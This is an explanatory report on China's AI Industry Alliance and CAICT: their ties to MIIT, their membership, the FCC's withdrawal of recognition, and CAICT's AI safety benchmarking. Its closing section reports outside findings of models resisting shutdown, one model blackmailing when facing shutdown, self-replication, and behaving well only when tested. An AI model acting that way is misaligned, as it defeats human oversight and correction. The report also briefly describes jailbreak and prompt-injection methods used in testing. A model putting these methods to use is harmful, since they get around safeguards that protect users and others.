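# China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance and CAICT as Contacts for Foreign Companies on AI Safety

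## What are CAICT and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state research and testing institute in Beijing that works on telecoms, the digital economy and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) is an association of more than 1,400 companies, universities and other organisations, and CAICT serves as its secretariat. AI safety is a small part of each body's work. But CAICT regularly tests large AI models for safety, and 17 Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments through the alliance in December 2024, so people abroad who work on AI safety have reason to know both.

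The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance shares the initials AIIA with a different organisation, the International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has its headquarters in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong organisation admits individuals as well as institutions and charges no fee, according to *International Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)*, a notice from METU, a Turkish university.

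### From the State Council to the secretariat

CAICT sits directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms and much of manufacturing and is itself under the State Council, China's cabinet. When the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, questioned the ownership of CAICT's test laboratory, the laboratory replied that its legal entity is CAICT, "a public institution wholly owned by the People's Republic of China" (FCC, *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory*, 2026). In China, a public institution is a body that the state sets up for service work such as research or teaching. It is neither a government department nor a company.

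It is harder to tell from the outside how tightly the ministry controls the institute. In its *Notice of Intent to Begin Proceedings to Withdraw Recognition* (2025), the FCC reasoned that the Chinese state controls MIIT, which in turn controls CAICT. The rule it applied covers any power to decide important matters, "whether or not exercised", so its reasoning bears on who could give CAICT orders, and much less on how often anyone does.

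The last link in the chain is the secretariat. Wang Yuntao, who presented himself as an official of both CAICT and the alliance, drew a secretariat into the alliance's organisation chart in *What we do to embrace the Intelligence New Norm*, a set of slides from the alliance's first months. CAICT's hand also shows at the alliance's meetings. At the plenary of February 2026, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, set out the alliance's tasks for the year, and a vice president of CAICT's AI research institute hosted the opening, as SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) recounts. (SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.)

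### What CAICT does all day

In its Car Connectivity Consortium member profile, *China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)*, CAICT gives its founding year as 1957. It was called the China Academy of Telecommunication Research until 2014, and some people in the industry kept using the old name for years. In a paper submitted to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms, the Chinese government listed the institute's work as policy research, standards, testing and verification, and consulting for industry (ITU, 2025).

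CAICT's policy work ranges from routine statistics to law. It issues monthly figures for mobile phone shipments in China, which fell 21.7 percent on the year to 21.856 million in September 2026, according to DoNews' *中国信通院*, a Chinese news site's running file on the institute. It also publishes white papers on subjects such as big data, blockchain and AI. Its experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, and it is one of the outside technical organisations that may take part in the state's security reviews of network products. DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by a project that translates and explains Chinese technology policy, reads the white papers as a way for MIIT to stake a claim to new technologies against rival centres of power in the party-state. That reading is eight years old, but nothing in the institute's position since then makes it implausible.

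CAICT's testing work began with telecoms equipment. It sells testing and certification under the brand CTTL, and during China's 5G trials it acted as a key technical certifier, checking whether equipment met performance standards. In March 2023, about four months after the release of ChatGPT, CAICT announced that it would build benchmarks for large language models. According to DoNews, one reason it gave was that most existing datasets and benchmarks were in English.

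The institute also drafts specifications, which set out what a product should do and how a laboratory can check it. It does much of this drafting through the alliance, which published 58 technical specifications in 2025. Drafting and testing support each other, since describing what a good speech-recognition service does is a step towards writing a test for it.

### How the alliance began

The alliance held its founding ceremony on 13 October 2017. The government had already called for such a body in a May 2016 plan for "Internet Plus" and AI, and in July 2017 the State Council used its national AI plan to tell companies, research institutes and universities to form one together.

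Accounts differ on who founded the alliance. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (2021), by Ngor Luong and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says four central agencies led the founding group: the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's main economic planner), the Ministry of Science and Technology, MIIT and the Cyberspace Administration of China. New America's *Translation* (2019), from the DigiChina project, says CAICT led the founding institutions.

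The two accounts, which both cite the alliance's own website, are compatible because the four agencies sponsored and supervised the alliance, while the institutes, chiefly CAICT, founded and ran it. In an endnote, Luong and Arnold list CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute among the founding institutions. Wang describes the alliance as founded "under the supervision" of the agencies. On the day of the founding, Cheng (2017) reported in *China calls for AI alliance*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that ministries and commissions backed the alliance and that institutes such as CAICT would lead it.

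This division of roles is common in China. Tsinghua University's *AI open alliance launched to pool resources for innovation and application* describes a separate AI alliance set up in Guangzhou by 17 universities and eight companies and research institutions. A department of the Ministry of Education guided them, and they put the secretariat at Tsinghua.

The new alliance began working on evaluation almost immediately. Ten days after the ceremony, it held a workshop on a test scheme for AI chips, and by the end of January 2018 it had held others on smart speakers, speech services, computer vision and AI security products.

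### Why it is not a trade association

Luong and Arnold write that a government sponsor typically sets up a Chinese industry alliance, gives it money and policy favours, and supervises its decisions. By contrast, the members of a Western trade association usually fund it, elect its board and use it to lobby the government. Chinese alliances also have corporate members, and the AIIA formally describes itself as market-driven and dominated by companies. China had 83 AI industry alliances in 2017 and 190 in 2019.

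Membership can also bring in public money. Hangzhou makes certain research subsidies conditional on joining the local technology alliance. The AIIA runs competitions whose winners receive state support, which few trade associations in Europe or America offer. iDeepWise won the alliance's medical AI contest in 2018 and received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies over three years and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund.

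The contrast with foreign industry associations can be overstated. Chinese planners studied American, European and Japanese alliances before building their own, and Western associations also write standards and sit on government committees. Luong and Arnold worked from a membership list of March 2020, when the alliance was less than half its present size, and they judged its effect on China's AI development uncertain. Their evidence does show, however, that the government directs the alliance. New America called it "pseudo-official", and *China's Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, a US government publication, describes MIIT as coordinating the fielding and testing of AI applications through its network of think tanks and industry alliances. A foreign company that works with the alliance is therefore dealing with an instrument of MIIT as well as with its own Chinese competitors.

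MIIT is not the only authority over AI in China, and other bodies will come up often:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator, with which public generative AI services must register; with three other agencies it also makes companies file their algorithms for review, as MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* notes.
- TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity, and Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it China's most influential AI standards body. CAICT experts sit on its working groups.
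- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025 and, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. CAICT is a member.

### One word for safety and security

CAICT often uses the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". English-speaking researchers usually distinguish between AI safety, which concerns the harm a system might do through its own faults or aims, and AI security, which concerns attackers who steal it, trick it or break it. *Anquan* is also part of the standard Chinese term for national security. Translators have to choose an English word, and their choice can make a text seem closer to a foreign reader's concerns than it is, or further from them.

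CAICT's 2025 report on the governance of AI *anquan* shows why the word is hard to translate. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, used both English words in the title of ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The report covers research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), a standard list of security flaws in language models, failures of "value alignment", and a news platform that blocked over 930,000 pieces of low-quality AI-generated content. An author writing in English would probably have covered security, safety and content moderation in separate papers. Its four authors come from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, a mix that suits a report on *anquan* better than one on AI safety alone.

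Observers disagree about how much to read into the word *anquan*. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that official use of it has begun to include the concerns of researchers abroad, including existential risk. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) urges caution and treats the companies' commitments of December 2024 as a case of imagined agreement. CAICT's report gives some support to both sides, since it covers both alignment and spam. A foreign evaluator who asks CAICT whether a model has passed its *anquan* tests will get a truthful answer, but those tests could cover almost any kind of risk, so it is better to ask which risks they covered.

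### Tests, certificates, recognition and promises

A similar looseness surrounds the word "tested". The telecoms business, where CAICT has the longest record, separates the steps clearly. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a phone in the United States. A laboratory measures the phone's radio emissions and writes down the results, which is testing. A certification body then examines the results and states that the phone meets the technical rules, which is certification. Neither step helps the manufacturer unless the FCC has agreed to accept the work of that laboratory and that certification body, and this agreement is recognition. (There is also accreditation, in which an outside organisation checks that a laboratory is competent. The FCC recognises foreign laboratories but does not accredit them.)

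CAICT's laboratory held accreditation from an American association, and from 2007 its measurements contributed to thousands of FCC equipment certifications. The FCC (2025) then adopted a rule denying recognition to laboratories, certification bodies and accreditation bodies that fail to show their independence from certain foreign governments, including China's. On 12 February 2026 it withdrew recognition from CAICT's laboratory, and it does not accept tests the laboratory has performed since then. The laboratory protested that nobody had produced evidence against the quality of its work. The FCC made no finding on quality and based its decision on the laboratory's state ownership, which the laboratory had conceded.

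The same distinctions hold for AI. A CAICT score for a language model is a test result, while a certificate adds CAICT's statement that the product met the institute's criteria. Regulators in China and elsewhere decide separately whether to accept either one, and they can change their decision for reasons unrelated to the test.

In a voluntary commitment, a company promises to do something, such as test its models before release. The value of the promise depends on the company's good faith and on other people's checking. The alliance's safety commitments are of this kind. A company can sign them without having passed any test, and a model can do well on CAICT's tests even if its developer has signed nothing.

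### Why a foreign company might want the contact

Contact with CAICT and the alliance appeals to most foreign firms for commercial reasons. CAICT helps write the specifications that products in China may later have to meet, and its staff advise on laws before they pass. A company with contacts there can learn about upcoming requirements and perhaps comment on drafts in time to influence them. SESEC, writing for European firms, expects the alliance to act as a "critical link between industry and MIIT" in *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). CAICT has also worked with foreign companies before. China's submission to the ITU mentions long-term partnerships with multinational companies, and in January 2022 the French operator Orange authorised one of CAICT's laboratories to carry out its 5G antenna tests.

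The case for contacting CAICT about AI safety is narrower but has some force. Its staff test Chinese models, deal with the developers through the alliance, and answer to a ministry with power over the industry. A foreign developer or evaluator could compare test methods with them, or ask how Chinese companies handle problems such as jailbreaks, without first needing an agreement between governments. CAICT also belongs to CnAISDA, the network that China presents to foreign safety institutes. The newsletter AI Safety in China, which lists CAICT as a member, noted soon after the launch that CnAISDA's domestic mandate and capacity to test models were unclear, though CAICT itself already had laboratories and a testing business before it became involved in AI safety.

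## Who runs the alliance, and what place do foreign companies have in it?

The alliance ranks its member organisations in three tiers: vice-chairs of the board, board members and ordinary members. The secretariat at CAICT and many working groups do most of the daily work. Foreign companies have belonged to the alliance, but they made up only about 5 percent of its corporate members in the one detailed count. It is hard to find out what membership entitles them to.

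### Three tiers of members

Most public knowledge of the tiers comes from a 2021 study by Luong and Arnold. They copied the membership list from the alliance's website on 26 March 2020 and looked up all 567 names by hand on company websites, in press coverage and in commercial databases. Among other things, they noted whether each member was a company, a university or a government body, whether it was state-owned, and whether it had a foreign parent. The alliance claimed 630 members at the time, so the list omitted about a tenth, perhaps only because of slow paperwork.

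New America had counted the tiers about nine months earlier, so it is possible to see how they grew.

| Tier | New America, June 2019 | Luong and Arnold, March 2020 | State-owned companies and government bodies, March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vice-chairs | 29 | 28 | nearly half |
| Board members | over 125 | 189 | 19 percent |
| Ordinary members | over 250 | 350 | 9 percent |

The top tier stayed almost the same size while the lower two grew quickly, so latecomers have probably had to start in one of the lower tiers. In 2019 the vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ZTE and the security company 360, along with Tsinghua University, Zhejiang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Luong and Arnold also name China Mobile and two large state groups, China Electronics Corporation and China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation.

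State-owned companies and government bodies made up only 78 of the 567 listed members, or about 14 percent, but they were heavily concentrated at the top.

The state's share of the top tier depends on which members count as state-owned. Luong and Arnold classed a company as state-owned if the central government's asset regulator oversaw it or if a business database showed state-affiliated shareholders, so a firm with a small state investor could have qualified. But they put universities in a separate category, although the three universities among the vice-chairs of 2019 are all public. If those three still had their seats in March 2020, adding them would take the state's share past half.

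The hand coding is also imperfect. The study's summary describes most corporate members as diversified and typically large, but its appendix counts 311 small companies and only 47 large ones. Ownership is easier to look up than staff numbers, so I don't expect errors that large in the state and foreign counts, but I would still allow some margin of error.

### Who holds the posts

The alliance is now much bigger. More than 300 delegates attended its plenary in Beijing in February 2026, where it reported 45 working groups and 1,439 members, according to SESEC. It had added 337 members in 2025. Luong and Arnold had found 10 working groups five years earlier. In an organisation this large, the people who set the agenda probably matter more than the vice-chairs.

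The alliance set up a Strategic Committee in 2025. Its chair, Wang Jiangping, is a former vice minister of MIIT, and its vice-chair, Gao Tongqing, comes from state-owned China Mobile. The committee's powers are unclear. In his speech at the plenary, Wang explained the government's action plan for AI in manufacturing.

Wei Kai, who heads the alliance's General Group, presented the annual report. SESEC noted after the next plenary, held in Wuhan in April, that he is also secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, the ministry's AI standards committee. CAICT also supplies senior staff to the secretariat. Wang Aihua, a deputy secretary-general of the alliance, is CAICT's deputy chief engineer, according to *AIIA智慧文娱委员会成立会在京成功召开* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Caijing about a new entertainment committee.

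The alliance is not formally part of CAICT, since it has its own members and board and four government agencies guide it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* nevertheless calls it "a part of CAICT", which is close enough for someone trying to arrange a meeting.

CAICT staff also lead much of the alliance's specialist work. Li Sun and Fan Wei, the head and deputy head of its Data Committee, both work at CAICT's AI research institute, according to SESEC's *AIIA Data Committee Convened First Plenary Meeting of 2026* (2026). The committee writes guidance on building datasets, works with companies to test ways of measuring dataset quality, and does research for the National Data Administration, a government agency. Companies and research institutes serve as its vice-chairs.

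The Security and Safety Governance Committee is the body most relevant to AI safety. Hu Naying of CAICT leads its governance group, according to *Naying Hu*, a short profile from AI Standards Hub. Companies are also represented on the committee's expert panel, where Bao Chenfu, who chairs Baidu's security technology committee, is a deputy head, according to his profile at the Cloud Security Alliance's Greater China branch.

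The founding of the entertainment committee on 3 September 2026 shows how the alliance divides work in a new field. Nearly 200 people came from talent agencies, video platforms, AI developers, research institutes and law firms. They had practical problems to discuss, such as who may license an actor's likeness and how to label AI-generated video. Shi Lin, who heads the safety governance department at CAICT's AI institute, described the preparations and set out a plan for research, industry rules and publications.

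A company, Beijing Cike Culture Media, co-leads the committee and promised to help with early work on standards. But the chair of the expert panel, Bi Maning, used to be deputy head of an information-security evaluation centre under the Ministry of Public Security, and two of his four deputies come from CAICT. Companies can clearly shape the details of such a committee's work, but within a group that CAICT helped to design and staff.

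### Whose priorities prevail

Because there are so many state members at the top of the alliance's membership tiers, Luong and Arnold thought it reasonable to assume that its activities reflect the central government's priorities, possibly more than industry's where the two differ.

The alliance, however, claims to be dominated by companies. Luong and Arnold trace this claim to a 2017 report on the election of China Unicom, itself a state-owned company, as a vice-chair. The membership figures give the claim some support, since companies made up 511 of the 567 named members and held most of the seats in every tier.

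There is decent evidence on the state's side:

- In 2018 China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a vice-chair, held a contest with the alliance for algorithms that served "military-civil integration", a national policy.
- Twelve projects reached the final of the alliance's 2019 medical AI contest, and a state-sponsored industrial park offered the winning teams support worth tens of millions of yuan, including cash, research subsidies and start-up loans.
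- Wuhan reserves part of its AI investment subsidies for projects in which an industry alliance takes part.

A start-up that hopes for such money has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the officials behind it. The sums matter less to a company as large as Tencent.

However, there is no public record of state members using their seats to outvote private ones. Luong and Arnold themselves point out that state-owned companies do not follow every order from above. They also found that members' own businesses often followed the market. Of the 158 members that worked only on AI, the largest group, 45, sold business services such as AI-enabled marketing and consulting, even though the government's action plan for the AI industry did not single out that field. This is evidence about the members more than the alliance's agenda, but it counts against the idea that companies simply take instructions.

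Some of the evidence fits either account. In December 2018 the alliance launched a benchmark for AI chips and argued that standards from individual private companies would not win recognition in the industry. Luong and Arnold connect this to the government's preference for central standards. But a small chip designer might also have wanted the alliance to set the benchmark, since the alternative could have been one written by a larger rival.

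Only a case in which the companies and the ministry wanted different things would settle the question, and I know of none on the public record. The February 2026 plenary offers a weaker test, because both an MIIT official, Gan Xiaobin, and Yu Xiaohui of CAICT set out plans there. Gan wanted stronger chips and industrial models, wider use of AI, more international cooperation, and better governance through security tools and industry self-regulation. Yu gave the alliance five tasks, four of which follow Gan's list closely: linking chip and model development, collecting valuable uses of AI, helping Chinese industries abroad while widening partnerships, and strengthening self-discipline. The fifth was a national platform for testing and validation, which would suit CAICT's testing business well.

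The companies may have been happy with this programme, but a ministry official and the head of a ministry institute presented it, to an alliance whose Strategic Committee chair is a former vice minister. I think this is better evidence for Luong and Arnold's conclusion than their tier percentages, which measure who sits on the board but not who decides.

### Foreign companies in the alliance

Luong and Arnold counted 27 subsidiaries of foreign organisations and one joint venture among the 511 corporate members, about 5.5 percent. Their report does not name the 28 or give their tiers, but those details are in the annotated dataset they released on GitHub. The vice-chairs that they and New America name include no foreign companies.

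The report's examples of robot makers in the alliance include Shanghai Fanuc, which Japan's Fanuc owns with Shanghai Electric and which may be the single joint venture. Its examples of self-driving companies include TuSimple, a truck company with Chinese founders that had its headquarters in San Diego at the time. TuSimple's Chinese arm could count as foreign under Luong and Arnold's definition, so the 27 foreign companies may not all be Western multinationals.

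There does not appear to be a public membership list for 2026, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. If foreign companies had kept their share of the membership, about 70 would belong today. This figure is not an estimate of how many actually belong, because nothing shows who has joined since 2020.

Recent appointments suggest that foreign companies are not prominent in the alliance. The Data Committee named nine new vice-chair organisations for 2026, including Baidu, a China Telecom data centre and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and SESEC pointed out that all the companies were Chinese. Caijing lists Tencent Video, iQiyi, Kuaishou and SenseTime among the entertainment committee's core members. Of the film and talent companies, the closest to an outsider is Emperor Entertainment, from Hong Kong. But foreign video platforms do little business in mainland China, so their absence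 from that committee is only weak evidence that the alliance excludes foreign companies.

Other Chinese AI bodies have publicly included foreign companies. Microsoft Research Asia's Shanghai branch and ABB, the Swiss-based engineering group, were among the 22 founders of a separate municipal AI alliance in Shanghai, according to the city's state-assets regulator. A China Daily (2025) list of organisations participating in a World Internet Conference programme includes the British Standards Institution and Nokia Shanghai Bell alongside Huawei and Tencent. Chinese organisers evidently have no general objection to naming foreign participants, though a city that wants investment may be keener to do so than a national alliance under four central agencies.

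#### What membership would allow

The alliance does not seem to have a public charter, fee scale or set of voting rules. It is therefore unclear whether a foreign subsidiary joins on the same terms as a Chinese company, whether it can become a vice-chair, or what ordinary members, foreign or Chinese, can vote on. A company would have to ask the secretariat, preferably in writing.

The 2020 list suggests that, in practice, foreign companies may need a local business to join. Those that Luong and Arnold identified were subsidiaries, and the list gave Chinese locations for nearly all members. Microsoft or Siemens could join this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not offer their models in China, have no obvious local business to join through, and there is no known case of a foreign AI developer joining directly from abroad.

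By joining, some foreign companies, such as chipmakers, would also be supporting a programme that aims, in part, to replace their products. The manufacturing plan that Wang explained in February begins with an "autonomous and controllable" technology base, official language for relying less on foreign suppliers. Yu's tasks included closer ties between Chinese chip and model development. Even if Chinese members have real influence, on this issue they may share the ministry's interests rather than the foreign member's.

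Officials did talk about international cooperation at both plenaries this year. In February, Gan described it mainly as work through the United Nations, BRICS and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which are forums for governments.

A foreign organisation can also make a formal agreement with the alliance without becoming a member. In June 2025 the alliance signed a memorandum of understanding with GSMA, the London-based association of mobile operators, at a trade show in Shanghai. The two agreed to share expertise and pilot results, collect case studies of language models in fields such as health care and customer service, and look into a worldwide competition for industrial uses of AI. The alliance also agreed to join LabLink, a GSMA initiative. In its announcement, GSMA presents the work as a way to develop technology and markets, and the joint projects do not include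 safety testing.

It is less clear whether foreign companies can take part in the Security and Safety Governance Committee. The people publicly linked to it come from CAICT and Baidu, and no source names a foreign participant. But no published rule excludes foreigners, so a subsidiary that joined the alliance might be able to attend. It might also find that the useful discussions happen in an expert panel it isn't invited to.

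Non-members have been able to comment on at least one of the alliance's drafts. In 2019, the alliance gave the public and its members a month to comment on a draft pledge on AI ethics and self-discipline, according to New America. The alliance kept the right to revise and interpret the text.

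## How does CAICT test AI models for safety, and what has it found?

CAICT's main safety test for AI models is the AI Safety Benchmark, which it developed with the alliance's Security and Safety Governance Committee. The benchmark is a set of questions or tasks used to compare models, and CAICT released the first results in April 2024. Since then it has reported that all 15 models in one group made things up in more than 10 percent of their answers, and it has rated two of 15 Chinese models as high-risk in a coding test. The benchmark mostly covers forbidden or offensive content, false statements and harmful code. It has produced almost no public results on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control.

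### What happens in a test round

For the 2026 round, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register their models. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). It is unclear whether the results have come out. In 2024 the rounds were quarterly, and CAICT was advertising for entries to the next one that August.

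Companies have a commercial reason to take CAICT's tests. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) is a study of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. Several experts told its researchers that developers use their scores to persuade customers that their products are good. CAICT also recruits participants through the alliance.

Once a company has registered, the testers could send its model questions through an API (the online connection that programmers use to reach a model), run their own copy from the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or visit the company. CAICT does not say in its main reports on the benchmark which method it uses. The choice can affect the result, because a company that supplies an API can see the questions and put extra filters between the model and the tester. A copy run from the weights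 lacks those filters, so it may do worse than the service the public uses.

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu publish the weights of many of their models, so CAICT could test those without the companies' help. A model's appearance in the results therefore doesn't prove that its developer cooperated. The 2026 round includes a test of an AI smartphone, which presumably requires the phone.

The testers then draw on a bank of questions, which in 2024 held 400,000 in Chinese, covering text, images and video. By January 2026 it had grown to more than a million test items, and over 30 organisations had helped to build the benchmark, according to CAICT's 2025 governance report. CAICT does not say how many items each model has to answer.

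Some items ask outright for something harmful. Others use an attack, which disguises or rewords the request to get the model to comply. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to forge an invoice might explain it if the user asks for a scene in a film script. In August 2024 CAICT added a separate set of attack methods, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text the model processes. CAICT now uses more than 20 methods, and its 2025 report on the AI industry counts over 80 templates for writing attack prompts.

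CAICT does not explain whether people or other AI models judge the answers in the AI Safety Benchmark. In the governance report, it advises developers to check factual answers against authoritative sources and to check that an answer fits what the user wrote, but it does not say that its own testers do this. CAICT warns in the industry report that AI models used as judges still have biases and that expert review is expensive.

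After testing, the company gets a certificate, which regulators need not accept, and the published results mostly leave out the models' names. Companies can advertise good results and usually stay anonymous when they do badly, so the advertised scores probably overstate how well the whole group did.

An outsider would have trouble repeating a round of testing. CAICT's industry report lists the main standards that MIIT's AI standards committee was working on in 2025. The general method for benchmarking large models had a project number, but the method for safety benchmarking was still at the proposal stage.

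### From forbidden content to phones and agents

The benchmark began with three categories, which CAICT renamed during 2024 without changing them much:

- "Content security" became "bottom lines and red lines". It covers politically sensitive and illegal content.
- "Data security" covers personal privacy and company secrets.
- "Science and technology ethics" became "social ethics". It covers discrimination, insults and hatred, public order and morality, physical and mental health, and something CAICT called "AI consciousness".

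In CAICT's benchmark, "red lines" mostly refers to things that a chatbot in China must not say. The phrase could easily mislead a foreign reader, because when Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists called for red lines in Shanghai in July 2025, they meant things that no AI system should ever do.

"AI consciousness" is the category closest to the concerns of researchers who study loss of control. It has two parts, "anti-human inclinations" and "appeals for rights". The meaning of the second is unclear because the Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same (*quanli*) and differ by one character. Jeffrey Ding's newsletter translated it as "appeal for power". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* prefers "rights", partly because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase for AI systems that ask for rights, but it notes that CAICT's graphic contained two other obvious typos, so this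 could be one too. A test for power-seeking would interest safety researchers much more than a test for chatbots that ask for legal personhood. Under either reading, the test seems to look at a model's written answers to questions, and a model could give reassuring answers but act differently when carrying out a task.

The published rounds then became narrower. The results for the last quarter of 2024 covered attacks, and those for the first quarter of 2025, published that May, covered only hallucination (made-up or false output). In ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025), Ding concluded that the benchmark's scope was shrinking, but he later withdrew this because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. CAICT has continued its testing, while Ding found that two other Chinese safety benchmarks, SuperCLUE-Safety and Flames, had not published an update since January 2024.

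By January 2026 CAICT had drawn up version 2.0 of the benchmark, with five dimensions: content, protection, application, scenarios and frontier. The governance report names them but does not describe the tests in each. CAICT may intend "frontier" to cover severe risks, since Chinese writers on AI often use the word for the most advanced models and their dangers, but this is a guess until CAICT publishes some of the questions.

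The 2026 assessments also have five categories, but different ones. ChinAI gives an example from each:

| Category | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Safety of coding models |
| Platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| Applications | Safety of AI smartphones |
| AI used for safety and security | Automation of security work by AI agents |
| Infrastructure | How much coding an AI does autonomously |

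This looks more like a list of services that CAICT offers to industry than a new set of questions for chatbots. It extends the institute's work to products in which a model is only one component, which makes sense because a phone can be insecure even if the model in it is safe. The agent test covers AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. CAICT has put it under AI *used for* security, so it may measure how well an agent does security work rather than whether the agent might do damage, which many safety researchers want to know.

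### How the benchmark relates to Fangsheng

CAICT has a bigger testing platform, Fangsheng, which mainly tests what models can do, such as reasoning, understanding images and working as agents. An early version appeared in 2022 under another name, and the platform is now at version 3.0. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax.

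*Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes the AI Safety Benchmark as a part of Fangsheng that CAICT first published separately. In its more recent industry report, CAICT presents the two as separate frameworks, with Fangsheng for capability and the AI Safety Benchmark for safety. For a company that wants its model tested, the difference is mostly in the names, because CAICT runs both. It matters more to someone reading the results, because a high Fangsheng score may have nothing to do with safety.

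CAICT can also test foreign models with Fangsheng. The December 2025 results drew on tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok-4 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5, as well as Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. In its industry report, CAICT wrote that leading language models had improved by 30 percent overall since the end of 2024, and that Chinese models matched foreign ones on basic abilities but were clearly behind on reasoning.

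By contrast, the models that CAICT has publicly linked to the AI Safety Benchmark are Chinese. CAICT withholds the names of so many tested models that a foreign one could be among them, but no safety score for a foreign model has appeared. CAICT evidently can reach American models, so access is unlikely to be the main obstacle to testing their safety.

### What the tests have found

CAICT's published safety results are scattered across quarterly announcements and long reports. The main ones are these:

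| Test | Models | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks, last quarter of 2024 | 9 multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and 7 language models | Scores without company names |
| Hallucination, 2025 report | 15 | All above 10 percent |
| Coding, July 2025 | 15, from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu | 1 controllable, 3 low, 9 medium and 2 high risk |
| Reasoning text, with Ant Group | DeepSeek-R1 | Sensitive content in 6 percent of reasoning processes |

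#### Political and social content

This is the benchmark's oldest subject, but few numbers on it are public. The most interesting result concerns DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. In their joint test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6 percent of these reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". A developer who filters only the final answer would miss this material, so the finding is useful to anyone who runs a reasoning model, whatever they think of China's list of sensitive subjects.

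CAICT also reported a "200% surge" in harmful output from one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 when testers used attacks that coax a model into misbehaving. That means the rate tripled, but the percentage increase alone doesn't show whether it rose from 1 to 3 percent or from 20 to 60 percent, a difference that would matter a lot to a customer.

#### Reliability

In the governance report, CAICT puts the hallucination rate above 10 percent for language models and above 30 percent for multimodal models. According to ChinAI, the 15 models varied widely. Hallucinations are a safety problem in the ordinary sense, because wrong medical or legal advice can hurt people. But the rate depends heavily on the questions, and a tester can raise it by choosing obscure facts or lower it by choosing famous ones. The 10 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a user will run into a mistake.

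#### Cybersecurity

The coding test is the most substantial safety test that CAICT has made public. CAICT's testers took code from open-source projects, turned it into risky examples and used attack prompts to write malicious instructions. The resulting set has more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages, with 14 kinds of coding task and 13 methods of attack.

In July 2025, CAICT ran its coding test on 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Zhipu's GLM family. It rated 11 of them medium or high risk. Two of the three companies make some of China's best-known models, and the results suggest that CAICT does not simply pass every model it tests.

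The test is part of a wider move towards what CAICT calls scenario-based assessment, in which it examines how a model might cause harm in a particular use and then assigns a risk level. This is probably more helpful to a business than an overall safety score, because a bank that wants a coding assistant, for example, has little reason to care how the model handles insults.

### How much of this concerns severe risks?

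CAICT has published very little testing for severe risks, and no score for a model's ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, to copy itself, or to resist being shut down. The "illegal content" category may include questions about weapons. But a refusal to answer such a question shows only that the model's safeguards worked that time, and severe-risk evaluators also want to know what the model could do if they failed. This is especially important for models with public weights, because users can retrain them to stop refusing.

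CAICT draws much the same distinction in the governance report, which lists the AI Safety Benchmark as an example of testing for "content safety". Its examples of work on dangerous capabilities are foreign: the Frontier Model Forum (a group of American developers) and METR, a non-profit that assesses whether models have reached thresholds for severe risk.

The coding test comes closest, because malicious code can do serious damage and a model that readily follows malicious instructions makes an attacker's work easier. But the test appears to measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, not whether it can find and exploit an unknown flaw in, say, a hospital's network. A model that fails may be too weak to pose much danger, while a capable model could still be dangerous after passing if a user knows how to get around its safeguards.

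None of this means that CAICT's staff are unaware of severe risks. They follow foreign research closely. In its two reports CAICT cites the following findings:

- Palisade Research, an American non-profit, found that OpenAI's o3 avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 tests.
- Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 percent of runs of a scenario in which it faced being shut down.
- A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models and concluded that 11 could replicate themselves.

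The governance report also describes ways to detect models that behave well only when they think they are being tested. All of this research comes from other organisations, but CAICT's reports present work such as its hallucination and coding tests as its own.

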